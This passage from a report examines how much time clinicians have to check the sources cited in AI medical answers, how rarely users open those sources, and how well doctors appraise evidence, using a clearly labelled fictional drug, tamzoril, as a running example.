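Later research suggests that electronic references let doctors answer more questions, but not always quickly. The blog Common Sense Family Doctor describes a 2022 study of 31 family and other generalist physicians in which online resources could answer 93 per cent of clinical questions, mostly through pre-appraised summaries. For 32 per cent of questions, however, finding the answer took more than five minutes, which the blog's author considers too slow for the point of care. The Iowa figures aren't directly comparable, because those doctors were free to give up.

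Searching the original research takes far longer. Ely and colleagues cited a study in which medical librarians spent an average of 27 minutes searching Medline, the main database of medical articles, for each question from Missouri family doctors. *Text summarization as a decision support aid* gives a similar figure of 30 minutes for clinicians, the length of two or three appointments, and attributes most of that time to appraising too many results.

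Clinicians prefer summaries to original research. Ellsworth, Homan and colleagues (2015), in *Point-of-Care Knowledge-Based Resource Needs of Clinicians*, surveyed staff and trainees at the Mayo Clinic, a large American academic hospital, and received 450 replies. When they searched, 57 per cent preferred synthesized sources such as UpToDate and 13 per cent preferred original research. Among medical students, 97 per cent preferred synthesized sources and none preferred original research. The barrier respondents chose most often was that searches take too much time.

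In their survey, Ellsworth and colleagues asked clinicians what they would like to see if the electronic health record offered links to references at the point of care, a design similar to an AI answer with citations. Slightly more respondents wanted a single link to one source than wanted several links to choose from. An AI answer with a long list of references therefore gives clinicians the less popular option.

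These preferences may partly reflect habit. UpToDate was the only synthesized source linked directly from the Mayo library's home page, and Ellsworth and colleagues acknowledged that respondents may have just named the sources they knew. They also noted that they had asked clinicians about their preferences instead of examining logs of what the clinicians did.

Clinicians say they pursue answers to their questions more often than observers have found. In a survey at a Massachusetts hospital system, Brassil, Gunn and colleagues (2017), in *Unanswered clinical questions*, found that 88 per cent of respondents said they often or always pursued answers to their clinical questions. Observers and interviewers had found that clinicians pursued around half of their questions. Some of the gap may be due to who replied, since only 18 per cent of those invited took part, and people who answer a librarian's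 survey about searching probably search more than most. Respondents may also have counted only the questions they remembered, and 47 per cent said they sometimes failed to pursue a question because they forgot it. Time pressure was the most common reason for not pursuing a question, cited by 80 per cent.

The same caution applies to any survey in which doctors say they check the sources of AI answers. A doctor can sincerely remember being careful because the times they looked something up are the ones they remember.

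### What 271 million questions show

AI has changed how quickly clinicians can get answers and how many of them use a machine to do so. More than 80 per cent of physicians use AI for work, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 39 per cent of physicians who use AI use it to get summaries of medical research or standards of care. Bagla and colleagues (2026) found that the hospital doctors they studied mostly used AI to supplement their own decisions and preferred a platform made for medicine.

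The largest dataset comes from OpenEvidence. In October 2026, Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published a JAMA study of 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians sent to the platform between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 556,200 of these users were physicians and that the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. About 90 per cent of users returned from one month to the next, according to the French-language blog post *OpenEvidence*.

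Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian report on the study, states that the average active user went from asking 18 questions a month to almost 40. Over the whole period, physicians averaged 37.1 questions in each month they used the platform, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5.

The average physician on OpenEvidence asks it 37.1 questions a month, or just under two a day, assuming 20 working days. The Iowa family doctors looked up about two questions per half-day, roughly twice that rate, which suggests that OpenEvidence is one reference among several for many of its users. Use varies widely among physicians, and some of the questions are probably follow-ups to earlier ones.

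Patel's team used a language model to sort the questions by purpose, and Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that only 51.9 per cent concerned clinical decisions. Clinicians also used the platform for general medical knowledge, for finding studies and guidelines, for teaching materials, and for paperwork such as insurance appeals. Besides the questions about treatment and diagnosis described earlier, 14.1 per cent of physicians' questions were about drugs. The tamzoril question would count as either a drug question or a treatment question.

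Emergency medicine had the highest share of questions outside the physician's own specialty, at 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent among surgeons. Joel Gordon, a family physician quoted by the Association of Health Care Journalists, said that emergency and urgent care doctors have just minutes to get through an enormous patient record. Checking an answer about an unfamiliar drug would leave them less time to read the chart, where the tamzoril patient's kidney function is recorded.

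The figure for emergency medicine may overstate how unfamiliar the topics are. Emergency doctors treat chest pain every day, but a system that sorts questions by topic could well classify questions about it as cardiology. A surgeon asking about diabetes drugs is more clearly outside their own field.

Younger physicians used the platform most. Those within ten years of graduation used it about 2.5 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, and residents and fellows about 1.8 times as much. Nonalgorithmic points out that these are the clinicians whose judgment is still forming.

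Three of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses its content to the company. Academics at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the research, which was federally funded. The commercial ties give little reason to doubt the basic counts. They would matter more if the team had assessed the answers' accuracy or their effect on patients, but it didn't.

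The published accounts of the study don't report how often users opened a source or how long they stayed there, which matters most for the question of verification. Nonalgorithmic lists how often clinicians check answers among the things researchers should start to measure. A website can ordinarily record which links people click, so OpenEvidence may already have much of the data.

In an editorial quoted by Common Sense Family Doctor, JAMA's commentators also noted that the study couldn't separate questions asked during a consultation from those asked while preparing for one. A doctor may have 20 minutes to read about a difficult case the evening before, but only one minute with the patient in the room. The commentators added that repeat use suggests users see value in the tool, but that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit".

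### A time budget for checking

The older timings can be used to estimate how many checks would fit into a lookup. In an experiment covered in a later section, lay readers who already had a short article in front of them took 45.8 seconds per check. At that speed, a doctor who spent the Iowa average of about two minutes on a question would have time for 2.6 checks, assuming that requesting and reading the AI answer took no time.

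The table applies the same speed to other amounts of time. It also includes an invented slower rate of three minutes per source, because a journal article takes longer to open and search than a short text.

| Time available | Where the time comes from | Checks at 45.8 seconds each | Checks at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Median search in Iowa | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 74 seconds | Average search on prescribing in Iowa | 1.6 | 0.4 |
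| 2 minutes | Roughly the average search in Iowa | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 minutes | Limit for a useful search, in the view of Common Sense Family Doctor | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 minutes | A whole short appointment | 13.1 | 3.3 |

AI answers typically have more references than this. In a study covered in the next section, the average was 9.5 references per answer. Checking each one at the faster rate would take 7 minutes and 15 seconds, which is between half and three-quarters of an Iowa appointment. In the audit by Lotan and colleagues, OpenEvidence returned about 33 citations per prompt. Checking all of those at the same rate would take about 25 minutes, nearly as long as the Missouri librarians needed to search Medline from scratch.

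Clinicians could take more or less time than the 45.8 seconds measured for lay readers. A doctor who reads trials regularly may find the relevant line faster. But the lay readers didn't have to follow a link, log in to a journal, or work out which of a dozen pages contained the claim. They also did only the support check, comparing a statement with a text. A doctor would have to read the methods section to discover that the tamzoril investigators excluded people with poor kidney function, and then open the patient's chart to see whether the exclusion applies to the patient.

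A doctor doesn't need to check every reference. In the tamzoril answer, the starting dose is the claim that could hurt someone, and one source supports it. At the faster rate, checking that source takes less than a minute, which fits within even the median Iowa search time. A doctor therefore has time for one well-chosen check of a simple claim, but not for a complete check during a consultation. It is doubtful that a doctor has time for even a single check that requires reading the methods.

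The time available for checking sources looks more generous over a whole day. The average physician on OpenEvidence asks just under two questions a day and would need about a minute and a half a day to check one source per answer, or about 13 minutes to check 9.5 references per answer. The Iowa doctors spent between seven and eight minutes a day on all their searches, so checking one source per answer would add about a fifth to that total, and checking every reference would nearly triple it.

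Some of this checking could happen after the patient has left. In the Mayo survey, 91 per cent of searches occurred before the patient interaction or within three hours of it. A doctor who prescribed tamzoril at ten o'clock could read the study at lunch and phone the pharmacy before the patient took a second dose. If a nurse injects the drug immediately, a later check can only prevent the next mistake. Checking later also depends on the doctor remembering to do it, and nearly half of the clinicians in the survey by Brassil and colleagues said they had dropped questions because they forgot them.

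### Access to the full text

A doctor with time to read a source may still be unable to open it, because many journals charge for their articles. The abstract, a summary of a few hundred words, is usually free.

Researchers have documented the problem of access most clearly in poorer countries. In *Evidence-based medicine among physicians working in selected public hospitals in eastern Ethiopia*, 62.1 per cent of physicians named their organisation's lack of access to paid databases as a barrier to finding and reviewing research. This was the most commonly cited barrier, ahead of not knowing how to find research reports (53.2 per cent) and lack of time or interest (51.7 per cent).

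Clinicians in rich countries face a milder version of this problem. Brassil and colleagues surveyed people whose hospital system gave them full use of a health sciences library. Still, 76 per cent said that easy access attracted them to particular journals, and 63 per cent named help with obtaining a specific article among the library services that best supported their needs. If people with a library choose what to read partly by how easy it is to open, a login page will probably stop many clinicians who have a patient waiting.

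OpenEvidence's content agreements solve part of this problem. The JAMA Network presented its agreement as a way to make research from its 13 journals more accessible to practising clinicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. But the company's licence may not cover its users, and an agreement with one publisher doesn't give access to another's journals. A doctor who can see only the abstract may be unable to check an accurate sentence that the system drew from the full text.

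An abstract is enough to check some claims but not others. The abstract of the 1999 Iowa paper gives the number of questions, the share that doctors didn't pursue, the average search time of under two minutes and the two literature searches. It omits the median search time of 60 seconds, the shorter searches for prescribing questions, the 10-to-15-minute appointments and the possible effect of the observer. A reader with only the abstract could confirm most sentences about the study's main results, but would think a typical search took about twice as long as it did.

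An abstract is sometimes enough to catch a mistake. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, the plan for an experiment with doctors, reports that clinicians "left unanswered" 702 of 1,101 questions in one American study and 477 of 1,062 in another. These numbers match the two studies by Ely and colleagues, but they count only the questions that doctors did not pursue. Adding those that doctors pursued without success raises the unanswered share from 64 to 71 per cent in the 1999 study and from 45 to about 67 per cent in the 2005 study. Anyone could catch the first error in under a minute by checking the 1999 study's free abstract. They would have to read the whole sentence containing "702", because finding the number alone would seem to confirm the claim.

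The tamzoril abstract would probably confirm the dose and that 30 of 48 patients improved. It might mention that there was no comparison group. The rule that excluded people with poor kidney function is more likely to be in the methods section, behind the paywall. Doctors who can read only the abstract therefore tend to be able to check whether a source supports a claim, but are less able to check whether the evidence is good or applies to their patient.

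### Where the saved time goes

An AI tool does the searching, so a doctor could spend the saved time on checking. Suppose a doctor used to spend two minutes on a question and now gets and reads an answer in one minute (an invented figure). The remaining minute is enough to check one source at the lay readers' speed, so the doctor spends no more time than before. On this view, the time budget above is too pessimistic because it treats checking as an extra burden, when it fits in the time the tool saves.

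This argument is sound up to a point, but the time saved is easy to exaggerate. Doctors rarely did the 27-minute Medline searches that an AI answer would shorten by enough to check dozens of references. In Iowa, they did them for two of 1,101 questions. A more realistic comparison is with checking a prescribing handbook or asking a colleague. Half of those searches took a minute or less, and for that half an AI tool may save a few seconds or nothing.

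Doctors may also use the time they save to pursue more questions. In the studies that Del Fiol and colleagues pooled, clinicians did not pursue about half of their questions, mainly because they lacked time or doubted that an answer existed. An AI tool reduces both barriers. If doctors pursued every question without increasing their total search time, the Iowa average of 118 seconds per pursued question would fall to about 43 seconds for asking, reading and checking.

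Using AI answers without checking them might still be good for patients. Without the AI, the doctor would often have no answer and act from memory, as the Iowa doctors most commonly did when they didn't pursue a question. If the tool is usually right where memory would have failed, asking more questions without checking the answers could prevent more harm than asking fewer and checking carefully. But that benefit would come from the accuracy of the answers, not from verification.

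Questions per user may have grown from 18 to almost 40 a month because clinicians spend saved time on asking more, but they may equally have moved questions over from UpToDate or Google, or started to use the platform for letters and teaching. Without a record of what the same people did before, the increase doesn't show how they divide their time.

To settle the matter, a study would have to follow the same clinicians before and after they received the tool. It could introduce the tool in randomly chosen clinics several months before the others and record every reference clinicians use in both groups. The logs would need to show how long each search took, whether the clinician opened a source, how long the source stayed on the screen, and whether a patient was in the room. Total search time alone would not be enough, because it could stay the same even if clinicians spent that time completely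 differently.

The defenders' view would gain support if clinicians spent less time finding answers and more time reading sources, especially for high-risk questions such as drug doses. If they asked twice as many questions but spent no more time reading sources, they would have used the time they saved to get more answers.

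## How often people open the sources of AI answers

The available records suggest that people rarely open even one source of an AI answer, though a doctor has time for about one well-chosen check per question. In March 2025, Google users clicked a source in an AI summary on about 1 per cent of the visits where a summary appeared. When researchers asked students to judge the accuracy of chatbot answers, the highest source click rate for any chatbot was about 12 per cent. No maker of a clinical tool appears to have published its click rate, so the evidence on doctors comes mainly from doctors' comments to journalists.

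### Saying, hovering and opening

People often confuse three measures of whether users check sources. Surveys and interviews record what users say they do. Mouse logs record hovering, or resting the cursor on a citation until a preview appears. Click logs and browsing histories record whether users opened the source.

People tend to describe their own habits too favourably, as they seem to have done in the survey by Brassil and colleagues. Hovering over a citation is at least real behaviour, but the preview usually shows little more than a title, a journal and a date. In the tamzoril case, it could reassure the doctor that the article exists but wouldn't show that the investigators enrolled nobody over 70.

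*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) analysed four weeks of logged hovers and clicks on English Wikipedia in spring 2019. Desktop readers hovered over a footnote for more than a second on 1.4 per cent of page views, but clicked through to a reference on 0.56 per cent. Just after hovering, they clicked the footnote itself 6.5 per cent of the time. A hover rate, such as the 9.77 per cent that Ding and colleagues reported in an experiment covered later, is therefore a poor guide to how many sources people opened.

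Opening rates also depend on whether researchers count answers or citations. If a user receives ten answers with ten citations each and opens one citation, the rate is 10 per cent of answers but 1 per cent of citations. A company could accurately advertise the higher figure.

A user who opens a source may not be verifying the answer. They may want more detail, or may close the page after reading the title. Opening rates are therefore an upper limit on how often people verify answers by reading the cited sources.

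### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

The best-known figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. The researchers repeated the searches in April, and 12,593 produced an AI summary. They then looked at the page each person had visited after searching.

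People clicked a link inside the summary on 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. That is roughly 126 clicks, or between 63 and 189 allowing for rounding. Most of the summaries (88 per cent) cited three or more sources.

The method could have missed some clicks. The researchers matched only the first three links in each summary, and Google may have changed the summary in the weeks before they repeated the search. They also checked only the next page each person visited, so they would not have counted someone who opened an ordinary search result before a cited source. The method could also have counted too many clicks, because when the same link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, the researchers credited the click to the summary. Even if the true rate were three times as high, people would have opened a source on only 3 of every 100 visits.

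Pew Research Center also found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. This doesn't show that summaries caused the difference. Only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words produced a summary, and 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more did. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its website, while someone who types a long question may only want the answer.

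In a field experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 American participants installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension hid Google's AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. Overviews appeared, or would have appeared if not hidden, on about 42 per cent of searches.

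On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people for whom it was hidden. On searches that wouldn't have produced an overview, the two groups barely differed (0.63 and 0.66). The overview's position also seemed to matter: clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 when it was at the top of the page, but barely changed when it was lower down. However, Google chose the position, so the kind of question may explain part of that contrast.

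These numbers count clicks on every outside link except advertisements, so they don't show how often people opened the sources the overview cited. But people who saw an overview clicked no outside link on 72 per cent of searches, so they opened a cited source on at most 28 per cent. The true share is probably far lower, because many of those clicks must have gone to ordinary search results.

Many people without an overview were probably clicking just to get an answer, so the clicks lost to overviews shouldn't be read as lost verification. Participants who lost the overviews were as satisfied with Google as those who kept them, and over 95 per cent of both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

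Hiding the overview added about 0.28 clicks per search among people who had said they were comfortable using AI tools, compared with 0.15 among everyone else. If comfort grows with practice, regular users of AI may become less likely to leave the answer page, though the experiment was too short to test this.

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, which resembles a chatbot more than a list of results. These participants made 0.36 outside clicks per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search in the control group, and they opened no outside page in 70 per cent of conversations. The researchers counted each conversation as one search, even if it included follow-up questions, so the number of clicks per question was probably lower still. But many participants dropped out or found ways round the extension, so those who remained may not be typical, and the researchers treat this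 comparison as exploratory.

### Clicks in chatbots

There is much less published data on chatbots. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates each use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions covered subjects such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The researchers asked the students to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but gave no instructions about the references.

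ChatGPT's references had the highest hover rate, at about 22 per cent, and the highest click rate, at about 12 per cent. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers, with average scores above 4 out of 5 for most systems.

Twelve students are too few to support a precise estimate. The average of 12 per cent could come from one student who opened a source every time and 11 who did so 4 per cent of the time. The paper's main text also doesn't make clear whether the rates are shares of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so opening 12 per cent of references would mean opening more than one per answer on average. If the rate is instead a share of answers, the students opened no sources for 88 per cent of them.

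The setting could have raised or lowered the rates. The students knew they were supposed to judge accuracy, which ordinary users rarely have in mind, but they hadn't chosen the questions, and nothing depended on their being right about topics like autumn leaves. The systems also date from July 2025, and companies have since changed both the models and how they display sources. The students hovered more than they clicked, and the study is useful mainly because it measured the two separately.

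### Medical readers before AI answers

Low opening rates long predate AI answers. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29 per cent of English Wikipedia page views in 2019, or about one in 300, according to Piccardi and colleagues. Of the 24 million web addresses that articles cited, 93 per cent received no clicks during the month studied.

Wikipedia's medical articles are a closer comparison with clinical tools, since many health professionals and students read them. *Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia* (Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared about 34,000 medical pages with the rest of Wikipedia over 32 days in spring 2019. The table shows the results, converted to events per 100 page views.

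| Event | Medical pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hover over a link, all devices | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Click on an outside link, all devices | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hover over a link, desktop | 2.34 | 1.08 |
| Click on an outside link, desktop | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Click on an outside link, mobile | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Medical readers hovered over citations more often than other readers but opened the sources less often. Maggio and colleagues suggest that these readers wanted to see what kind of evidence lay behind a statement without reading it. Someone with medical training can learn from a preview whether the source is, for example, a recent systematic review or an old textbook. A preview helps readers check that a source exists and gives a hint about its quality, but it rarely settles whether the source supports the sentence.

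The evidence on whether paywalls also put readers off is mixed. Only 22.1 per cent of the research citations from PubMed carried a "freely accessible" label, and the researchers found no sign that readers clicked the labelled links more often. But in their own data, Piccardi and colleagues found that references containing words such as "free" and "pdf" attracted more clicks on science and technology pages.

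Medical subjects did not seem to lead readers to open sources noticeably more often, even though a mistake about medicine can be more serious than one about a film. Readers of medical pages clicked fewer outside links overall, but that doesn't clearly show that they open fewer sources. Nearly all of the gap comes from mobile devices. On desktop computers, where reading a journal article is easiest, they clicked outside links about as often as everyone else. The count also appears to include links that aren't citations, such as a band's official website, and medical pages probably have fewer of those that people want to visit.

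These rates aren't directly comparable with those for AI answers, because a Wikipedia page is long and a reader may look at only one paragraph. Not opening a source is also less risky on Wikipedia because, as with a textbook, an error that one reader corrects is less likely to mislead later readers.

### What clinicians report

In May 2026, NBC News published an investigation of OpenEvidence. NBC interviewed over two dozen doctors, hospital administrators, medical students and healthcare researchers, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* reports that when NBC asked doctors how often they clicked through to the sources, "most said they only do so when they get an unexpected result".

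This is weak evidence about how common the habit is. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and some weren't practising doctors, so "most" may refer to quite a small number of people. They were also describing their own behaviour from memory. Still, their answer doesn't make them look careful, so it is a little more believable than a claim to check everything. If they remember being more careful than they were, they may also skip checking some unexpected results.

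OpenEvidence told NBC that about 65 per cent of US doctors used its tool in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. Suppose that doctors opened a source only when a result was unexpected, and that this happened in one encounter in 20, which is an invented figure. They would have left the sources unopened in more than 25 million encounters that month.

Logs of how often users open sources could replace this guesswork, but no public data of this kind have turned up for OpenEvidence or any other clinical AI tool. An average rate would help, but it would be more useful if OpenEvidence also reported separate rates for drug doses, teaching materials and paperwork, and for questions inside and outside the user's specialty.

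### The case for checking only surprising answers

The doctors NBC interviewed may be behaving sensibly. When an AI answer matches what a doctor already believes, two sources of information support the same conclusion. If they conflict, either the doctor or the tool must be wrong, and reading the cited source may show which. A doctor who has time to check only one answer should probably choose one that conflicts with what they believe.

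An example with invented numbers shows how well this can work. Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The doctor is surprised by 30 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones, opens a source for each of these 75, and accepts the rest. Assume the best case for this defence, in which the source reveals the error in each wrong answer the doctor checks, and the doctor notices it.

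The doctor catches 30 errors with 75 checks. Checking 75 answers chosen at random would catch an average of only 7.5. At the lay readers' speed of 45.8 seconds per check, the doctor's 75 checks take 57 minutes, while checking all 1,000 answers would take almost 13 hours. An opening rate of 7.5 per cent can therefore be a good use of time, and a low rate is not always a sign of negligence.

But the doctor misses the other 70 errors. They are among the 925 answers the doctor accepts without checking, so 7.6 per cent of those answers are wrong. The doctor already knew that 10 per cent of all the tool's answers were wrong, so the feeling that an answer looks fine raises the doctor's justified confidence in it only from 90 to 92.4 per cent.

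Under this policy, a doctor can catch at most the share of errors that look wrong. The doctor would probably have missed the errors in both the defibrillator and tamzoril answers, because the doses looked plausible.

With these numbers, a doctor who checked unsurprising answers at random would need about 13 checks to find one error. That would take about ten minutes at the lay readers' speed, or 40 minutes at three minutes per source. It would be a waste of time for a question about the history of a disease, but 40 minutes seems worthwhile to prevent one error in a dose that could put someone in intensive care. So the defence holds for low-stakes questions but needs an exception for dangerous ones, whether or not the answer is surprising.

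A doctor who opens sources only when an answer is surprising will miss any mistake the tool shares. Suppose the doctor learned years ago that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and later trials showed it isn't. If the tool gives the new advice, the doctor is surprised, opens the source, and may well learn something. If it repeats the old advice, the doctor notices nothing odd and moves on. The doctor and the tool may share quite a few mistakes, since both learned from the same older literature.

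### Surprise outside the doctor's own field

Doctors have fewer expectations outside their own field, so an answer there is less likely to surprise them. epocrates, which makes a reference app for clinicians and so competes with other tools, argues that a lack of verification can be manageable on a highly familiar subject but is far harder to handle in less familiar areas. A physician it quotes, Dr Ashoo, adds that an AI system will never tell the user that it is only about 50 per cent certain. "Never" is too strong, because some systems do express doubt, but an inexperienced reader can't tell from a confident tone which sentence to check.

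In the next table, the same hypothetical doctor gets another 1,000 answers, this time about an unfamiliar specialty. The tool is just as accurate, but fewer of its errors and more of its correct answers look odd to the doctor.

| | Own field | Unfamiliar field |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that surprise the doctor | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Correct answers that surprise the doctor | 45 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
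| Answers checked | 75 | 100 |
| Checks per error caught | 2.5 | 10 |
| Errors among the unchecked answers | 7.6% | 10% |

In the unfamiliar field, the doctor opens more sources but catches fewer errors, because wrong answers are no more likely to be surprising than correct ones. Checking one answer in ten at random would work just as well. Real doctors would probably do somewhat better, because general medical knowledge carries over between specialties. But if surgeons ask 70 per cent of their questions outside their own specialty, as the JAMA study found, these rates imply that checking only the answers that surprise them would catch just 16 per cent of the errors.

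OpenEvidence may also be less accurate on the subjects where doctors are least likely to be surprised by a wrong answer. According to Gizmodo, some healthcare providers NBC interviewed said the tool occasionally got things wrong or exaggerated, particularly on rare conditions and unusual cases. Few doctors have firm expectations about a disease they have never seen. People also tend to look things up because they don't know the answer, so doctors' questions are disproportionately about subjects where surprise is the least reliable sign of an error.

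Better models could weaken the signal further, because developers are likely to eliminate the absurd errors that testers notice first. If improvements cut the errors in the doctor's own field from 100 to 40, and only four of those were surprising, selective checking would catch 10 per cent of errors, down from 30. Patients would still be much safer because of the better model, rather than the citations, since the number of errors that slip through would fall from 70 to 36.

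### Whether a low average hides careful checking

Someone who opens only one source in a hundred might still open the one that most needs checking. People use Google to settle arguments about actors and to find out when a shop closes, and it isn't a problem if they don't open the sources for those answers. They may open sources more often when they ask about something serious, such as chest pain.

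The overall rate of 1 per cent limits how often people could have opened a source for serious searches, but the limit depends on how many searches were serious. If 5 per cent of the searches in Pew's data were serious, to take an invented share, people could have opened a source for at most 20 per cent of them, even if they never opened one for any other search. If only 1 per cent were serious, people could have opened a source every time. Pew Research Center didn't report clicks on cited sources by topic, so its figures don't show which case is closer to the truth. Agarwal and Sen plan to analyse different kinds of query in a later version of their paper.

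A low average would be harder to excuse in a clinical tool, because more of the questions matter. About 52 per cent of the questions in the JAMA study concerned clinical decisions. If users opened a source for 10 per cent of all answers (again an invented figure), they would have opened one for at most 19 per cent of the answers about clinical decisions.

The little evidence on stakes gives only modest support to the idea that people check sources when it matters. Piccardi and colleagues found that readers clicked references on 0.68 per cent of views of short Wikipedia articles and 0.27 per cent of views of comparable long ones, and that they clicked more often on low-quality articles. This looks like selective checking, but the researchers think that people were mostly looking for information the article lacked. Readers were most likely to click references about births, deaths, marriages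 and other personal matters, which suggests that they were more curious than cautious.

Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's AI overviews can have no sources to open even when the stakes are high. Doctors interviewed by NBC said they opened a source when a result was unexpected, which is different from opening one when a mistake would be dangerous.

Doctors could decide when to check sources by how dangerous a mistake would be. The French-language blog post *OpenEvidence* advises them to check the cited sources for any answer that guides treatment, and to be stricter the further the question is from their own practice. This rule would cover the tamzoril dose, which the surprise test would miss. It also calls for more care on unfamiliar subjects, where surprise is least reliable.

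Opening one source for each question about a clinical decision wouldn't take doctors long. The average physician on OpenEvidence asks 37.1 questions a month. If about half concern clinical decisions, opening the sources would take about 15 minutes a month at the lay readers' speed, or just under an hour at three minutes per source. A doctor who checked only the questions about drugs, roughly five a month, would need about 16 minutes at the slower rate.

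## How well clinicians judge the evidence they find

A doctor who opens a source still has to judge it. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* (Lee, Davis and colleagues, 2026) advises emergency physicians to prefer AI tools that cite sources and to evaluate those sources themselves. Clinicians can probably do part of this well, such as confirming that an article states a particular dose. But many doctors in training misread basic statistics, and in experiments, searching the literature led clinicians to abandon some correct answers as well as some wrong ones.

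### Reading one abstract

Suppose an AI tool recommends tamzoril, the fictional painkiller, for the 82-year-old patient and cites a larger trial than the one with 48 people. The doctor can open only the abstract, which is also invented:

> We randomly assigned 240 adults aged 40 to 70 with nerve pain after shingles to tamzoril 100 mg twice a day (120 patients) or placebo (120 patients) for eight weeks. The main outcome was the change in pain on a scale from 0 to 10. Pain fell by 2.1 points with tamzoril and 1.8 points with placebo (difference 0.3, 95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.8). Of ten secondary outcomes, sleep improved more with tamzoril (P = 0.03). Thirty patients on tamzoril and ten on placebo left the trial early. Tamzoril improves sleep and is a promising treatment for pain after shingles.

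The doctor might start with the population. The investigators enrolled nobody over 70, and the abstract gives no information about kidney function.

The comparison is better than in the smaller study, because the placebo group shows how much the pain fades without the drug. But the investigators didn't compare tamzoril with the painkillers doctors already use, so the trial can't show whether the patient would do better on one of those.

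Pain, the main outcome, barely differed between the two groups. The confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from slightly worse than placebo to 0.8 points better. Because it includes zero, the result isn't statistically significant, and even the top of the range is less than one point out of ten.

The last sentence of the abstract relies on sleep instead. P = 0.03 means that if tamzoril had no effect on sleep, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 per cent of the time. But the investigators measured ten secondary outcomes. If the drug affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one P value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

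The doctor also has to look for bias. A quarter of the tamzoril group left the trial early, compared with one in twelve of the placebo group. If they left because the drug made them dizzy or did nothing for them, the patients who stayed would make it look better than it is. The size of this bias depends on how the investigators counted the people who left, which the abstract doesn't explain.

Finally, the doctor has to decide whether the result applies to this patient, given her age, kidney function and other medicines. If the AI answer called tamzoril "a promising treatment", the abstract would support it word for word, so the doctor would find the problem only by appraising the trial.

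### What doctors in training know about statistics

Two well-known tests of these skills are the Fresno test, which requires written answers to open questions about clinical cases, and the Berlin questionnaire, which is multiple-choice. Windish, Huot and Green note in *Medicine Residents' Understanding of the Biostatistics and Results in the Medical Literature* (2007) that most earlier assessments of residents (doctors in specialist training) took place at a single programme. Residents scored well below experts in evidence-based medicine.

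Windish and colleagues wrote a 20-question multiple-choice test, with no calculations, on the methods most common in 239 articles from six general medical journals. The 277 residents who took it in 2006, from 11 programmes in Connecticut, got an average of 41.4 per cent right. Ten fellows and faculty members with research training averaged 71.5 per cent.

| Task | Residents who answered correctly |
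|---|---|
| Recognize the purpose of a double-blind study | 87.4% |
| Interpret a relative risk | 81.6% |
| Interpret a P value | 58.8% |
| Recognize the definition of bias | 46.6% |
| Interpret an odds ratio adjusted for other factors | 37.4% |
| Judge the strength of evidence for risk factors | 17.0% |
| Interpret a 95% confidence interval and its statistical significance | 11.9% |
| Interpret a Kaplan–Meier analysis, which tracks events such as deaths over time | 10.5% |

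The main result of the tamzoril trial is a confidence interval that includes zero, and only about one resident in eight could answer the question on confidence intervals. Kaplan–Meier analysis is also fairly common, appearing in a fifth of the articles that Windish and colleagues reviewed.

The average score may understate how well residents could check a citation. Several questions asked them to identify a statistical test, which a reader seldom has to do. Residents also had little reason to try hard, because the survey was anonymous and most took it at the start of a lunchtime lecture. But the two lowest scores were both for interpreting results, which a reader checking a citation has to do.

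More experienced residents did no better. Those less than a year out of medical school scored 45.2 per cent, while those who had graduated at least 11 years earlier scored 34.5 per cent, though that group had only 11 people. Regular readers of medical journals scored about the same as everyone else. The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's knowledge faded, but it gives no reason to expect doctors to learn statistics just by practising medicine.

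Medical knowledge does seem to help with the simpler task of judging whether a source is credible. In *The Influence of Medical Expertise and Information Search Skills* (2025), medical students and residents found more relevant medical information online and used more credible sources than computer science students, even though the computer science students were better at searching. A doctor is therefore likely to notice if an AI tool cites a dubious website, but a weak trial in a respected journal is harder to spot.

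### Confidence and training

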